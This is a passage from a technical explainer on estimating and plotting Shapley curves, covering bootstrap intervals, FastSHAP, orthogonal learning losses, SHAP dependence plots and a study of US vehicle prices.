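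But that average is uncertain because it depends on which cars are in the sample. This sample has one new car at 20 and two old ones at 11, but another might have two new cars and one old one, with an average of 17. The residuals from the regression on engine power alone, 6, −3 and −3, do include this variation. Building outcomes from each subset's own residuals therefore gives a more realistic variance.

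All the residuals of one observation share the same weight V_i. This preserves the correlation between the errors of different components, which matters because the Shapley formula adds some components and subtracts others.

### Why the second fit needs a wider bandwidth

The wider fit lets the bootstrap reproduce the estimator's bias. This bias is proportional to the true curve's curvature, so the artificial data must come from a curve with about the right curvature.

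The fit with the usual bandwidth is too rough for estimating curvature. Its height at a point may be accurate, but small random wiggles have a large effect on its curvature. The variance of the estimated curvature is proportional to 1/(nh^(d+4)). The usual bandwidth is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), which keeps nh^(d+4) constant, so collecting more data doesn't reduce the noise in the curvature. Miftachov and colleagues therefore require h_s/g_s to approach zero as the sample grows, which makes this noise disappear. The wider bandwidth must also shrink, or the second fit would never approach the true curve.

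With these choices and some further conditions on the noise, they prove that the distribution of the bootstrap gaps approaches the distribution of the real error at any point inside the support. The proof covers one point at a time and only the component-based estimator.

### How often the intervals cover the truth

Miftachov and colleagues tested the intervals on a function of two inputs:

m(x) = −sin(2x_1) + 0.1x_2 + 2 cos(x_1) sin(x_2)

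They simulated 1,000 datasets for each sample size and checked how often the interval contained the true value at a single point, x = (−0.5, −0.5). For intervals with a nominal coverage of 95%, the results were:

| n | Input 1, normal noise | Input 2, normal noise | Input 1, t-distributed noise | Input 2, t-distributed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 85% | 92% | 86% |
| 250 | 93% | 89% | 92% | 87% |
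| 500 | 93% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 93% | 91% | 94% | 94% |
| 4,000 | 95% | 93% | 94% | 95% |

With 1,000 datasets, each figure is accurate to within about two percentage points. The intervals are therefore close to their nominal coverage in large samples. With 100 observations and normal noise, however, the interval for input 2 misses three times as often as it should. The two curves have the same error to leading order, so the difference between the inputs must come from the smaller components.

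The 2023 preprint says that the intervals "almost" reach the desired coverage. The 2024 revision drops "almost" but reports the same figures. Both attribute the remaining shortfall to the bias of local linear smoothing.

The wider bandwidth probably contributes to this. The simulations used g_s = 4 log(log n) h_s, which is 6.1 times the usual bandwidth at n = 100 and 8.5 times at n = 4,000. If the inputs are independent with variance 4, as in the other simulations, the best bandwidth for the full regression at n = 4,000 is about 0.21, so the wider one is about 1.8. Smoothing with that bandwidth reduces the wave sin(2x_1) to a few per cent of its height. The artificial data then come from a much flatter curve than the real one, so the bootstrap reproduces little of the bias. This would also explain why adding the quantiles instead of subtracting them, if the simulations did so, did little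 harm.

The test point is also an easy one because it is only a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean of each input, where data are plentiful, and the total curvature there is about a quarter of its maximum. By the large-sample formulas, an interval without bias correction would cover the truth about 94% of the time at this point but less than 80% of the time where the curvature is greatest. Coverage could therefore be noticeably worse elsewhere on the same curve. It could also be worse with more inputs, since the study tested coverage only with two.

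### One point or the whole curve

These are pointwise confidence intervals, so the 95% applies to each point separately. A plot might show the contribution of engine power at 50 values of horsepower, with an interval at each. If the 50 intervals were independent, the chance that at least one missed the true curve would be

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

and on average 2.5 of them would miss.

Intervals at neighbouring points use many of the same observations, so their misses tend to cluster. This makes the chance of at least one miss lower than it would be if the intervals were independent. If the slice is long enough for about ten separate neighbourhoods, the chance of at least one miss is roughly 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%, still far above the 5% that a reader might expect from a shaded region labelled "95%".

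A reader of such a plot therefore can't conclude with 95% confidence that:

- the whole true curve lies inside the shaded region;
- the input matters somewhere, because a few of the intervals exclude zero;
- the contribution is non-zero throughout a range that the reader picked out after seeing the plot.

An analyst who wants to know whether engine power contributes more at 300 horsepower than at 150 should choose the two points in advance and bootstrap the difference between their contributions, because checking whether their intervals overlap is not enough.

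Miftachov and colleagues warn that their intervals are pointwise and shouldn't be mistaken for confidence bands, which would cover the whole curve at once. Yet in their study of vehicle prices, they use the intervals to separate significant from non-significant ranges of an input. Pointwise intervals can suggest such ranges, but they don't control the chance of a false finding somewhere along the curve.

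For a limited number of points, the Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy. If each of 50 intervals has 99.9% coverage, there is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain their true values, however they depend on one another. With normal errors, these intervals are about 68% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. They also need far more than 1,000 bootstrap repetitions, because only one gap in 2,000 lies beyond each limit. The guarantee doesn't extend to the curve between the 50 points.

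A true confidence band would be based on the largest error along the curve. In each bootstrap repetition, the analyst would record the largest gap relative to its standard deviation. The analyst would then set the band's width everywhere using the 95% quantile of these maxima. Wolfgang Härdle and James Stephen Marron developed simultaneous error bars for ordinary regression in 1991. Miftachov and colleagues build on that work, but their proof covers only single points.

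Whitehouse and colleagues provide intervals for population averages of the curve's size, but not for the curve itself. The closest result to a band for a Shapley curve is in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, where the payoff is the expected effect of a treatment given the known characteristics of a person. The raw Shapley function is generally too rough for errors that shrink like n^(−1/2), so the method targets a smoothed version:

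φ_j^K(x) = ∫ K(x, x′) φ_j(x′) f(x′) dx′

Here K is a kernel that gives most weight to people similar to x. The error of the whole smoothed function is approximately normal in large samples. A bootstrap can then set a single limit on the distance between the estimated and true smoothed functions, which gives a band that covers the true smoothed function everywhere at once.

With a suitable kernel, such as a normal one on a bounded region, the smoothed function is zero everywhere only if the raw function is. The method can therefore test whether a characteristic matters for anyone, which pointwise intervals can't do. But the band doesn't show the height of the raw curve. For evenly spread data and a normal kernel with standard deviation 1, smoothing shrinks the wave sin(3x) to about 1% of its height relative to a constant, so the smoothed versions of two raw curves that differ by large, rapid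 waves can both fit inside a narrow band.

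## Estimation with machine learning and many inputs

Shapley curves become harder to estimate with each added input because the number of subsets grows and more data is needed to reduce the error, which falls at the rate n^(−4/(4+d)).

| Inputs | Subsets | Data needed to halve the MISE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3.4 times as much |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 times as much |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 64 times as much |

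Estimating Shapley curves with many inputs takes a lot of computing time and a lot of data. Sampling subsets of the inputs, or training a network to output Shapley values, reduces only the computing time. Estimating the curves with less data requires an assumption about the population.

### Sampling subsets

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, set out the result behind KernelSHAP's regression. The Shapley values at x are the numbers φ_1, …, φ_d that minimise

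E_s [ v(s) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈s} φ_i ]²

under the constraint that they sum to v(N) − v(∅). The expectation is over a random subset s, neither empty nor full, whose probability is proportional to 1/[C(d, |s|) · |s| · (d − |s|)], where C(d, |s|) is the number of subsets of that size.

For the powerful new car, the only such subsets are the engine alone and age alone, which are equally likely. They raise the payoff by 4 and 2, which is 4 short of the 10 that the contributions must sum to. Least squares splits the missing 4 equally, so the engine gets 6 and age gets 4, as before.

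With many inputs, KernelSHAP replaces the expectation with an average over sampled subsets. Very small and very large subsets have the highest sampling probabilities. With 20 inputs, 30% of draws contain either one input or 19, although only 40 of the roughly one million possible subsets are of these sizes. Many draws are therefore repeats, and 1,000 draws contain only about 700 different subsets.

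Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, worked out how many subsets of inputs to sample when estimating a global importance score. Their payoff for a subset s is the accuracy of the best possible prediction from the inputs in s. They split the estimation error into a part from the limited data and a part from sampling subsets, and showed that the variances of the two parts add. If the number of sampled subsets is proportional to the number of observations n, both variances shrink like 1/n. An analyst with 10,000 observations and 20 inputs could therefore sample 10,000 subsets instead of using all 1,048,576.

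Estimating a Shapley curve takes even fewer draws in large samples, because its estimation error shrinks more slowly. The variance from sampling m subsets is proportional to 1/m, so it becomes negligible if m grows faster than n^(4/(4+d)). But the component-based method still requires a separate regression for each sampled subset, and sampling doesn't make the regression on all the inputs any more accurate.

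### Training a network to output the curve

KernelSHAP solves a new regression for every x, which is slow for an analyst who wants a curve at thousands of points. FastSHAP instead trains a neural network that takes x and outputs all d Shapley values at once. Computing exact Shapley values as training examples would be too expensive, so Jethani and colleagues train the network on the payoffs themselves:

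1. Draw a case x from the data and a random subset s with KernelSHAP's probabilities.
2. Run the network on x to get φ̂_1, …, φ̂_d, then add the same amount to each so that they sum to v(N) − v(∅).
3. Calculate the squared error [v(s) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈s} φ̂_i]².
4. Adjust the network slightly to reduce this error, and repeat with new draws.

Suppose the network outputs 5 and 2 for the powerful new car. These should sum to 10, so step 2 adds 1.5 to each. The results, 6.5 and 3.5, are closer to the true values of 6 and 4. Jethani and colleagues prove that this adjustment brings the outputs closer to the true values overall.

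With enough data and a flexible enough architecture, the network that minimises the average error outputs the exact Shapley values at almost every input that occurs, so it has learned the fitted model's Shapley curve. The method works with conditional or marginal payoffs. By default, it approximates conditional averaging with a second model trained to reproduce the original model's predictions from incomplete inputs.

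On three datasets with 12 to 96 inputs, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy of a single pass through the FastSHAP network. This comparison excludes the computation for training, which used 32 to 64 subsets for each sampled case, so FastSHAP saves computation only if the user wants many explanations. Accuracy was also measured against the fitted model's Shapley values, not the population's. The training error is an average over the data, so the network may be unreliable at unusual combinations of inputs, such as those on a slice that holds the other inputs at rare values.

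### Structure that reduces the need for data

An analyst can beat the rate n^(−4/(4+d)) only if the regression function belongs to a smaller class than all functions with two continuous derivatives.

The simplest such class consists of additive functions, which have no interactions. If m is additive and the inputs are independent, the curve of input j is the one-dimensional function g_j(x_j). Miftachov and colleagues note that the curve's MISE can then shrink like n^(−4/5) for any number of inputs. The analyst can estimate g_j by marginal integration or by backfitting, which repeatedly re-estimates each g_j from the residuals after subtracting the other terms. If m also has functional ANOVA terms with two inputs, but none with more, the MISE can shrink like n^(−2/3), the rate for a pair of inputs.

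If the inputs are correlated, g_j is still the marginal curve of an additive function but no longer its conditional curve. If the function has interactions, an additive fit has an error that more data will not remove, as the additive rule for the ten cars did.

A less restrictive assumption is that m is composed of functions that each have few inputs. For example, a car's price might depend on its performance and its condition. Performance depends on power and weight, and condition depends on age and mileage. This function has four inputs, but each of its parts has only two. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber showed in 2020 that deep neural networks can exploit this structure. If no part has more than d* inputs, their typical error shrinks roughly like n^(−2/(4+d*)).

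Miftachov and colleagues state that Shapley curves can have the same rate if the inputs are independent and the analyst uses deep networks to estimate the components. They add that nobody has yet established when the resulting errors are approximately normal, so the usual confidence intervals are unavailable.

| Assumption about m, with 20 independent inputs | Rate of the MISE | Data needed to halve it |
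|---|---|---|
| Two continuous derivatives | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as much |
| Composed of parts with at most two inputs | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as much |
| Additive | n^(−4/5) | 2.4 times as much |

### The marginal curve as a nested regression

Machine learning methods can often find structure that the analyst has not specified. But they usually limit overfitting by simplifying the function they fit, which introduces bias. Whitehouse and colleagues developed a method that limits how much this bias affects the estimate of the marginal Shapley curve.

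They start by comparing two cases. Let x be the case to explain and x′ another case that supplies the values of the unknown inputs. For each subset s, the payoff is m(x_s, x′_{−s}), the average outcome for a case that takes the inputs in s from x and the rest from x′. Shapley's formula then gives input j a contribution relative to that one case, ψ_j(x, x′; m). The marginal curve is its average over the population:

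φ_j(x) = E[ψ_j(x, X′; m)]

For the engine of the powerful new car, the calculation is:

| Comparison car x′ | Share of cars | Engine's contribution relative to x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful, new | 0.1 | 0 |
| Powerful, old | 0.2 | 0 |
| Weak, new | 0.4 | 10 |
| Weak, old | 0.3 | 7.5 |

The weighted average is 6.25, the marginal contribution calculated earlier. The 7.5 in the last row is the average of two changes. Replacing the weak engine adds 5 if the car is still old (11 − 6) and 10 if it is already new (20 − 10).

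The curve is therefore the result of two regressions, one inside the other. The inner one estimates m from inputs and outcomes. The outer one draws random pairs of cases, calculates ψ_j for each pair, and predicts it from the first case alone. A learner could fit the outer regression by minimising the average of

½ [φ(X) − ψ_j(X, X′; m̂)]²

over a flexible class of functions φ, such as neural networks. But this converges to the curve of the fitted model m̂. The additive rule for the ten cars gives a powerful engine a marginal contribution of 4.9 in every car. However many pairs the learner draws, it will return 4.9 for the powerful new car instead of 6.25.

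### Using residuals to correct the curve

The missing 1.35 is the Shapley value of the rule's error, and the residuals contain information about it. The rule is 2.4 too low for powerful new cars, 0.6 too high for weak new ones, 1.2 too high for powerful old ones and 0.8 too low for weak old ones. Applying the marginal formula to these errors gives exactly 1.35.

This calculation needs the average error for a powerful engine combined with an age drawn at random from all cars. Half of all cars are new, so this average is ½ × 2.4 − ½ × 1.2 = 0.6. But only a third of powerful cars are new. To get the right average from their residuals, the learner must multiply the new car's residual by 1.5 and each old car's by 0.75. These weights are the density ratios ω_s(x) from the conditions on the support.

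Whitehouse and colleagues build this correction into the loss that the learner minimises:

½ [φ(X) − ψ_j(X, X′; m̂)]² − [Y − m̂(X)] Σ_s ω_{j,s} ζ_s(X, X′) φ(X_s, X′_{−s})

Here ω_{j,s} is again the signed weight of component s in the Shapley formula. The factor ζ_s is the density ratio at the real case divided by the ratio at the recombined case, ω_s(X)/ω_s(X_s, X′_{−s}). The loss is a weighted sum over subsets, so a program can save time by sampling the subsets.

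If the density ratios are correct, the minimiser is the true curve even when m̂ is wrong, because the second term adds back the Shapley curve of the model's error. If m̂ is correct, the residuals average zero at every x, so the second term has no effect on average, even when the ratios are wrong. An error remains only if both are wrong, and it depends on the product of their errors. In the example of the ten cars, suppose the ratios for the engine alone and for age alone are both 10% too large. The correction is then 1.365 instead of 1.35, so the engine's estimated contribution is wrong by only 0.015.

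Statisticians call such a loss Neyman orthogonal. Small errors in m̂ or the ratios have no first-order effect on its minimiser.

### How accurate the learned curve is

The error guarantee of Whitehouse and colleagues has two parts:

mean squared error of φ̂ = O(r_n²) + O(mean squared product of the errors in m̂ and ζ̂)

The first part is the error that would remain if m and the density ratios were known, and r_n is larger when the learner chooses φ̂ from a richer class. If the errors of m̂ and ζ̂ both shrink like n^(−1/4), the second part, which depends on their squared product, shrinks like 1/n, whereas the uncorrected learner would have a squared error of order n^(−1/2).

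Even with the correction, a function of many inputs remains hard to learn. For a class with a fixed number of parameters, r_n² is about (log n)/n. For a rich class of functions with three inputs and two derivatives, it is about n^(−4/7), the rate of the kernel estimators. The guarantee also requires that the class contain the true curve, that the density ratios lie between two positive constants, and that the analyst estimate m̂ and ζ̂ from separate data.

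Whitehouse and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with five correlated normal inputs and a regression function that included sine waves and interactions. They used neural networks with three hidden layers to estimate both m and the curve of the second input. For each sample size, they used six random seeds and measured the mean squared error at 200 points. They also compared fitting both networks to all the data with fitting each network to a separate half.

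| n | Corrected loss, all data for both networks | Uncorrected loss, half the data for each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.681 | 1.745 |
| 20,000 | 0.141 | 0.288 |

These two rows differ in both the loss and the use of data, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from the correction. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the correction consistently improved accuracy and that using all the data twice helped most in small samples. In theory, the corrected loss's advantage should grow, but in these figures the ratio of the errors fell from 2.6 to 2.0.

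The test was also favourable in that the density ratios came from a normal model and the inputs were normal. But it went beyond the theory, because correlated normal inputs have unbounded density ratios and the more accurate version used the same data for both networks.

### Why an average is easier to estimate than a point

Even when a curve is estimated well, its error at each point usually shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2). The curve's average over the population, or the average of its square, can often be estimated with an error that shrinks at that rate.

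The difference comes from how many observations each estimate uses. An estimate at a point uses only the observations in a window that has to shrink as the sample grows, so the number it uses grows more slowly than n. A population average uses the whole sample, so noise that makes the curve too high in one place and too low in another largely cancels.

There are exceptions. If the inputs take only a few values, as in the ten-car example, each combination has a fixed share of the population, so the error at a point can also shrink like n^(−1/2). The same is true if the curve follows a known formula with a few unknown parameters.

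Bias does not cancel in the same way. Suppose an estimated curve is 10% too flat everywhere, so φ̂ = 0.9φ. The average of φ̂² is then 0.81 times the average of φ², or 19% too low. With three inputs, the typical error of a smoother shrinks like n^(−2/7). At n = 10,000 and with equal constants, this is about seven times n^(−1/2), so a narrow interval around the uncorrected average could easily miss the true value.

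### Intervals for mean squared and mean absolute SHAP

Analysts often summarise an input's importance by the average size of its SHAP values, measured as mean absolute SHAP, E|φ_j(X)|, or mean squared SHAP, E[φ_j(X)²]. For the engines of the ten cars, these are 3.05 and 11.4 when computed from the marginal values. Whitehouse and colleagues construct confidence intervals for both measures.

For mean squared SHAP, they average the following quantity over all pairs of observations, using each pair in both orders:

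φ̂(X)² + 2φ̂(X) [ψ_j(X, X′; m̂) − φ̂(X)] + α̂(X′) [Y′ − m̂(X′)]

The first term is the uncorrected estimate, and the second corrects for errors in φ̂. If m̂ is right, the first two terms together average φ² − (φ̂ − φ)², so the only remaining error is the squared error of the curve. For the curve that is 10% too flat, the estimate is 1% too low instead of 19%. The third term corrects for errors in m̂, again by reweighting residuals, with weights α̂ that combine the density ratios and the slope 2φ̂.

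The resulting estimate's error is approximately normal and shrinks like n^(−1/2), so the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This requires the error of φ̂ to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), along with similar conditions on products of the other errors. If the analyst assumes only two derivatives, the curve's error shrinks like n^(−2/(4+d)), which is fast enough only when there are three or fewer inputs. With more inputs, a reliable interval requires further structure, such as additivity.

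Mean absolute SHAP is harder because the absolute value has a kink at zero, where its slope changes from −1 to 1, and the correction uses the slope at φ̂. If the true value is 1.1 and the estimate is 0.9, the correction recovers 1.1. But if the true value is 0.1 and the estimate is −0.1, the slope has the wrong sign and the corrected figure is −0.1 instead of 0.1. Assuming that φ_j is never close to zero would avoid this, but many inputs are irrelevant for some part of the population.

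Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace |u| with the smooth function |u| tanh(β|u|), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and a larger β makes the bend at zero sharper. With β = 10, the function is practically 1 at u = 1, about 0.076 at u = 0.1 and about 0.001 at u = 0.01. The approximation is accurate for large contributions and exact at zero, but too low in between.

The analyst has to increase β with the sample size n, fast enough to make this bias negligible but slowly enough to keep the bend smooth. If the density of |φ_j(X)| is bounded near zero, β must grow faster than n^(1/4), and the error of φ̂ must then shrink faster than n^(−3/8). The one-dimensional rate for additive functions, n^(−2/5), is only slightly faster than this. Mean absolute SHAP, the more common summary, therefore needs a considerably better estimate of the curve than mean squared SHAP does.

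When an input matters for nobody, its true importance is zero and the usual standard error also approaches zero, so the normal approximation fails. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it too wide. Their experiments test only the learned curve, so they don't show how often the intervals contain the true value in samples of ordinary size.

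### Conditional importance measured by prediction loss

Gnasso constructs intervals for a global score based on conditional averaging. The payoff of a subset is the negative of the expected squared error when someone predicts the model's output from the inputs in that subset:

V(s) = −E[(f(X) − v(s; X))²]

The Shapley values of this game divide the variance of the model's predictions among the inputs. If a fitted model predicts the prices in the ten-car table, its predictions have a variance of 15. The engine alone explains 6.86 of this, age alone explains 4, and the two together explain all of it. The engine's Shapley value is ½ [6.86 + (15 − 4)] = 8.93, and age's is 6.07.

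The calculation requires the average prediction given each subset of inputs, which Gnasso estimates by drawing the unknown inputs from a fitted copula. Random noise from these draws would make the squared error too large on average. With 20 draws and a conditional variance of 4, the excess would be 4/20 = 0.2. Gnasso instead splits the draws into two halves, calculates the prediction error with each half, and multiplies the two errors. This removes the excess because the noise in the two halves is independent.

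In simulations with 500 observations, five independent normal inputs and a linear function, the 95% intervals contained the true score in 91% to 96% of datasets. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the estimated standard errors were too small, so coverage fell to 73% and 68% for those two and did not improve with more data. Fitting the wrong type of copula also reduced coverage, to 80% and 88% for the two inputs affected. For inputs this strongly correlated, Gnasso recommends reporting one score for the group or using a bootstrap to estimate the variance.

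Williamson and Feng's score describes the population rather than a fitted model, because its payoff is the accuracy of the best possible prediction of the outcome. It needs no separate correction term, because the best prediction function maximises accuracy and small errors near a maximum have only a second-order effect. The regression errors must still shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so having many inputs remains a problem without further structure.

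### Inference on a projection of the curve

A global score doesn't show where an input matters. In 2025, Pawel Morzywolek, Peter Gilbert and Alex Luedtke proposed a compromise. Whitehouse and colleagues describe it as a method for inference about the projection of the Shapley curve onto a limited set of smooth functions, a ball in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The projection is the function in this set closest to the curve on average.

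Their method can test whether the projection is zero, even when the input is irrelevant, a case they handle with a bootstrap. But the projection can miss features of the true curve. For example, if the set contained only straight lines and the true curve were x² − 1 for a standard normal input, the projection would be zero everywhere. A richer set reduces this risk, but an interval for the projection is also an interval for the true curve only if the curve belongs to the set.

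## Drawing and reading the curves

With three inputs, a Shapley curve is a function of three variables, so plotting all of it would take four dimensions. A line plot can show how the curve varies with one input, and a surface plot can show two. The analyst has to decide how to handle the remaining inputs, and two accurate plots of the same curve can look very different depending on that choice.

### Slices, surfaces and averages

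The simplest plot is a slice, which holds the other inputs at chosen values and shows φ_j against x_j. One slice of the engine's curve might show its contribution in new cars, and another its contribution in old cars. Slices are easy to read and leave room for confidence intervals, but the number needed to cover a curve grows quickly with the number of inputs. With a low, a middle and a high value for each of the other inputs, a curve with three inputs needs 9 slices and one with ten needs 19,683.

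A surface plot varies two inputs at once and shows φ_j as height, or as colour in a heatmap. It shows the whole curve if the model has only two inputs; otherwise the analyst still has to fix the rest. Showing confidence intervals would require two more surfaces, one above the estimate and one below.

An average keeps x_j on the axis and averages φ_j over the other inputs. If the inputs are correlated, there are two ways to do this. The analyst can use the other inputs' distribution in the whole population, or their distribution among cases with the given x_j. For the ten cars, the conditional curve of the engine gives these values, in thousands of euros:

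| Plot | Weak engine | Powerful engine |
|---|---|---|
| Slice for new cars | −1.86 | 6 |
| Slice for old cars | −1.86 | 3.5 |
| Average over the ages of all cars | −1.86 | 4.75 |
| Average over the ages of cars with that engine | −1.86 | 4.33 |

Half of all the cars are new, which gives ½ × 6 + ½ × 3.5 = 4.75. Only a third of the powerful cars are new, which gives ⅓ × 6 + ⅔ × 3.5 = 4.33. Neither average is the engine's contribution in any actual car. If the inputs are independent, both averages equal the main effect f_j(x_j).

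### A product of two inputs

An average can hide an input's contribution completely. Let m(x) = x_1x_2, where the inputs are independent and each has mean zero. Someone who knows only one of the inputs expects an outcome of zero, so E(Y), m_1(x_1) and m_2(x_2) are all zero, and

φ_1(x) = ½ [0 − 0] + ½ [x_1x_2 − 0] = x_1x_2/2

The possible plots of this curve are:

- At x_2 = 1, the slice is x_1/2, a line that slopes upwards.
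- At x_2 = −1, the slice is −x_1/2, a line that slopes downwards.
- At x_2 = 0, the slice is zero everywhere.
- The average over x_2 is x_1 E(X_2)/2, which is also zero everywhere.

A reader who saw only the average might conclude that input 1 is irrelevant, even though it contributes at every point where neither input is zero. The full surface is a saddle, high where the inputs have the same sign and low where they have opposite signs.

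Correlation between the inputs also changes their contributions. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) considers the function x_1 + x_2 + a·x_1x_2, where the inputs are standard normal with correlation α. At x_1 = x_2 = 1, the conditional contribution of each input is 1 + ½a(1 − α). With no correlation, each input receives its main effect of 1 and half of the interaction, as in the example above.

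For the product alone, with standard normal inputs and correlation ρ, the conditional curve is

φ_1(x) = ½ [x_1x_2 + ρ(x_1² − x_2² − 1)]

Its average among cases with a given x_1 is ½ρ(2 − ρ²)(x_1² − 1). At ρ = 0.8 this is about 0.54(x_1² − 1), so the curve is U-shaped instead of flat. When the inputs are positively correlated, an extreme x_1 of either sign usually comes with an x_2 of the same sign, which makes the product large.

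### The SHAP dependence plot

Most users of SHAP see a scatter plot rather than a slice or a surface, with one point for each row in a sample of the data. Each point's horizontal position is the row's value of input j, and its vertical position is that input's SHAP value for the row. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents this SHAP dependence plot as a richer alternative to the partial dependence plot, which only shows a line.

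For the product of two independent standard normal inputs, the points form a bow tie. At x_1 = 0 they are all at zero. At x_1 = 2 the contribution equals x_2, so the points have a standard deviation of 1. Colouring each point by its value of x_2 shows that the contribution rises with x_1 when x_2 is positive and falls when x_2 is negative.

Analysts often draw a smooth line through the points. A smoother averages the contributions of rows whose x_j is close to the target value, and those rows have whatever values of the other inputs usually accompany that x_j. The line therefore estimates

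E[φ_j(X) | X_j = x_j]

which is the average in the last row of the ten-car table. It is not a slice, because the other inputs change along the line whenever they are correlated with x_j.

The difference can be large even without an interaction. In the earlier linear example with coefficients 2 and 3 and a correlation of 0.8, the conditional curve is φ_1(x) = 3.2x_1 − 0.8x_2. A slice at x_2 = 0 has a slope of 3.2. Along the smoothed dependence plot, x_2 rises on average by 0.8 for each unit of x_1, so the slope is 3.2 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.56.

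*Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) applied the plot to hospital data, with a stroke severity score as the input and a poor outcome as the prediction. A line through the mean SHAP value at each score nearly matched the partial dependence line. Close agreement is common but not guaranteed when the inputs are correlated and interact. Among the ten cars, replacing a weak engine with a powerful one raises partial dependence by 7.5 and the average marginal SHAP value by 7.26.

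### What the vertical scatter means

Points with the same x_j can have different heights, and users commonly read this scatter as a sign of interactions. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proved a result supporting this reading for boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. If an input enters such a model additively, all its points lie on a single curve, its partial dependence shifted up or down.

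Mayer illustrated the result with 82,017 synthetic insurance claims by injured workers. One model allowed each tree only a single split, so no inputs could interact, and the points for each input Mayer plotted followed a single curve. In a second model, all inputs except the date of the accident and the worker's sex could interact. The points for each of those two inputs still followed a single curve, while the points for the others scattered.

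The amount of scatter in the plots depends on the scale of the prediction. Mayer's plots show contributions to the logarithm of the expected cost. In the first model, being female adds 0.32 to this logarithm, which multiplies the expected cost by about 1.38. On the dollar scale, the inputs' effects multiply, so every input interacts with the others and the same model's plots would show scatter.

Scatter in true conditional values doesn't prove an interaction, because correlation alone can make a conditional curve vary with the other inputs. In the linear example, the conditional contributions at any given x_1 have a standard deviation of 0.48. Mayer's result is for TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for tree models by Lundberg's group. It avoids this problem because TreeSHAP gives an input no credit for trees that don't split on it.

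Even when an interaction causes the scatter, the plot doesn't show which other input is involved. Lundberg and colleagues studied a mortality model in which people with the same systolic blood pressure had quite different SHAP values for it. Colouring the points by age suggested that age was the other input. To check this, they calculated SHAP interaction values, which separate the contribution of each pair of inputs from the main effects. They then split the plot into two, one showing the interaction between blood pressure and age and the other showing the rest of each SHAP value. Most of the scatter was in the interaction plot.

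Colouring works less well when several inputs interact at once. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) proposes dividing the cases into regions instead and drawing a separate average for each. The algorithm repeatedly splits the data on other inputs, choosing splits that make the effects of the input of interest as similar as possible within each region. In the paper's example of bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour of the day differs between working days and other days, which a single average hides. For the product of two standard normal inputs, averaging φ_1 separately over positive and negative values of x_2 would replace the flat line with two lines with slopes of about 0.4 and −0.4.

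### Vehicle prices in the United States

Miftachov and colleagues used slices, a surface and dependence plots in their study of vehicle prices. Manufacturers often set prices by taking vehicles apart to cost the components, surveying customers, or applying standard mark-ups to production costs. The researchers propose Shapley curves as an alternative based on market data.

The data cover 38,435 vehicles sold in the United States from 2001 to 2020, collected by Argonne National Laboratory. From 20 recorded characteristics, the researchers chose the three most important for predicting price: horsepower, weight and length. They accepted a less accurate prediction in exchange for curves that a reader could interpret. The pooled data have these characteristics:

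| | Minimum | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsepower | 70 | 181 | 260 | 310 | 808 |
| Weight, pounds | 1,808 | 3,322 | 3,970 | 5,042 | 8,039 |
| Length, inches | 106 | 180 | 192 | 219 | 290 |
| Price, thousands of dollars | 8.9 | 24.1 | 31.2 | 41.2 | 191.5 |

They divided the data into three periods: 2001–2007 (12,230 vehicles), 2008–2013 (11,955) and 2014–2020 (14,250). For each period they estimated the curves with the component-based method and drew a slice with bootstrap confidence intervals for each input.

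The surface plot pools all the years and shows how the contribution of horsepower varies with horsepower and weight for vehicles 190 inches long. The contribution is greatest for very light vehicles with powerful engines, such as sports cars. It increases with horsepower and decreases with weight, so the same engine adds more to the expected price of a light car than of a heavy one.

The horsepower slices are for vehicles that weigh 3,500 pounds and are 190 inches long. Horsepower contributed less to price in each successive period, with the largest drop between the first and the second. Miftachov and colleagues attribute this to technological progress, which made powerful engines cheaper to produce.

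The curves alone don't establish that explanation, because each one compares vehicles with the average for its own period. Suppose the inputs are independent and each additional horsepower always adds $100 to the price. If average horsepower rises from 220 to 260, the contribution of a 300-horsepower engine falls from $8,000 to $4,000, but the slope of the curve stays at $100 per horsepower. A change in slope would therefore be better evidence of a change in the price of horsepower than a change in height.

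The slices for weight are taken at 190 horsepower and a length of 190 inches. A low weight reduces the expected price. The curve levels off at about 4,000 pounds and then rises again. Its two ends are further apart in later periods, and the confidence intervals widen towards both ends. In 2014–2020, the interval for a very low weight includes zero, so its contribution is not significant. The 2023 preprint reports the same for 2001–2007, but the 2024 revision mentions only 2014–2020.

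In the first two periods, vehicle length mostly makes no significant contribution beyond about 230 inches. The curve for long vehicles slopes downward more steeply in recent years.

They conclude that Shapley curves are useful for understanding prices, and that the intervals let a company identify the significant ranges of a characteristic. However, pointwise intervals can only suggest such ranges.

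### The comparison with smoothed SHAP values

Miftachov and colleagues also compared their slices with SHAP values from XGBoost, a widely used boosted-trees program, with its default settings. They calculated these values with KernelSHAP, using every subset of the inputs and assuming the inputs were independent. They then drew a smooth line through the points.

The smooth line for weight uses every vehicle in each period, so it averages over the horsepower and length of vehicles with a given weight. The slice next to it holds horsepower and length fixed. The two lines would therefore generally differ even if both methods used the same value function and estimated it perfectly.

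For horsepower, the researchers made the comparison fairer by using only vehicles whose weight and length were close to the median. The points then come from a narrow region around a slice, and the smooth line approximates that slice. The two lines still differed, which they consider unsurprising because the assumption of independent inputs can be misleading.

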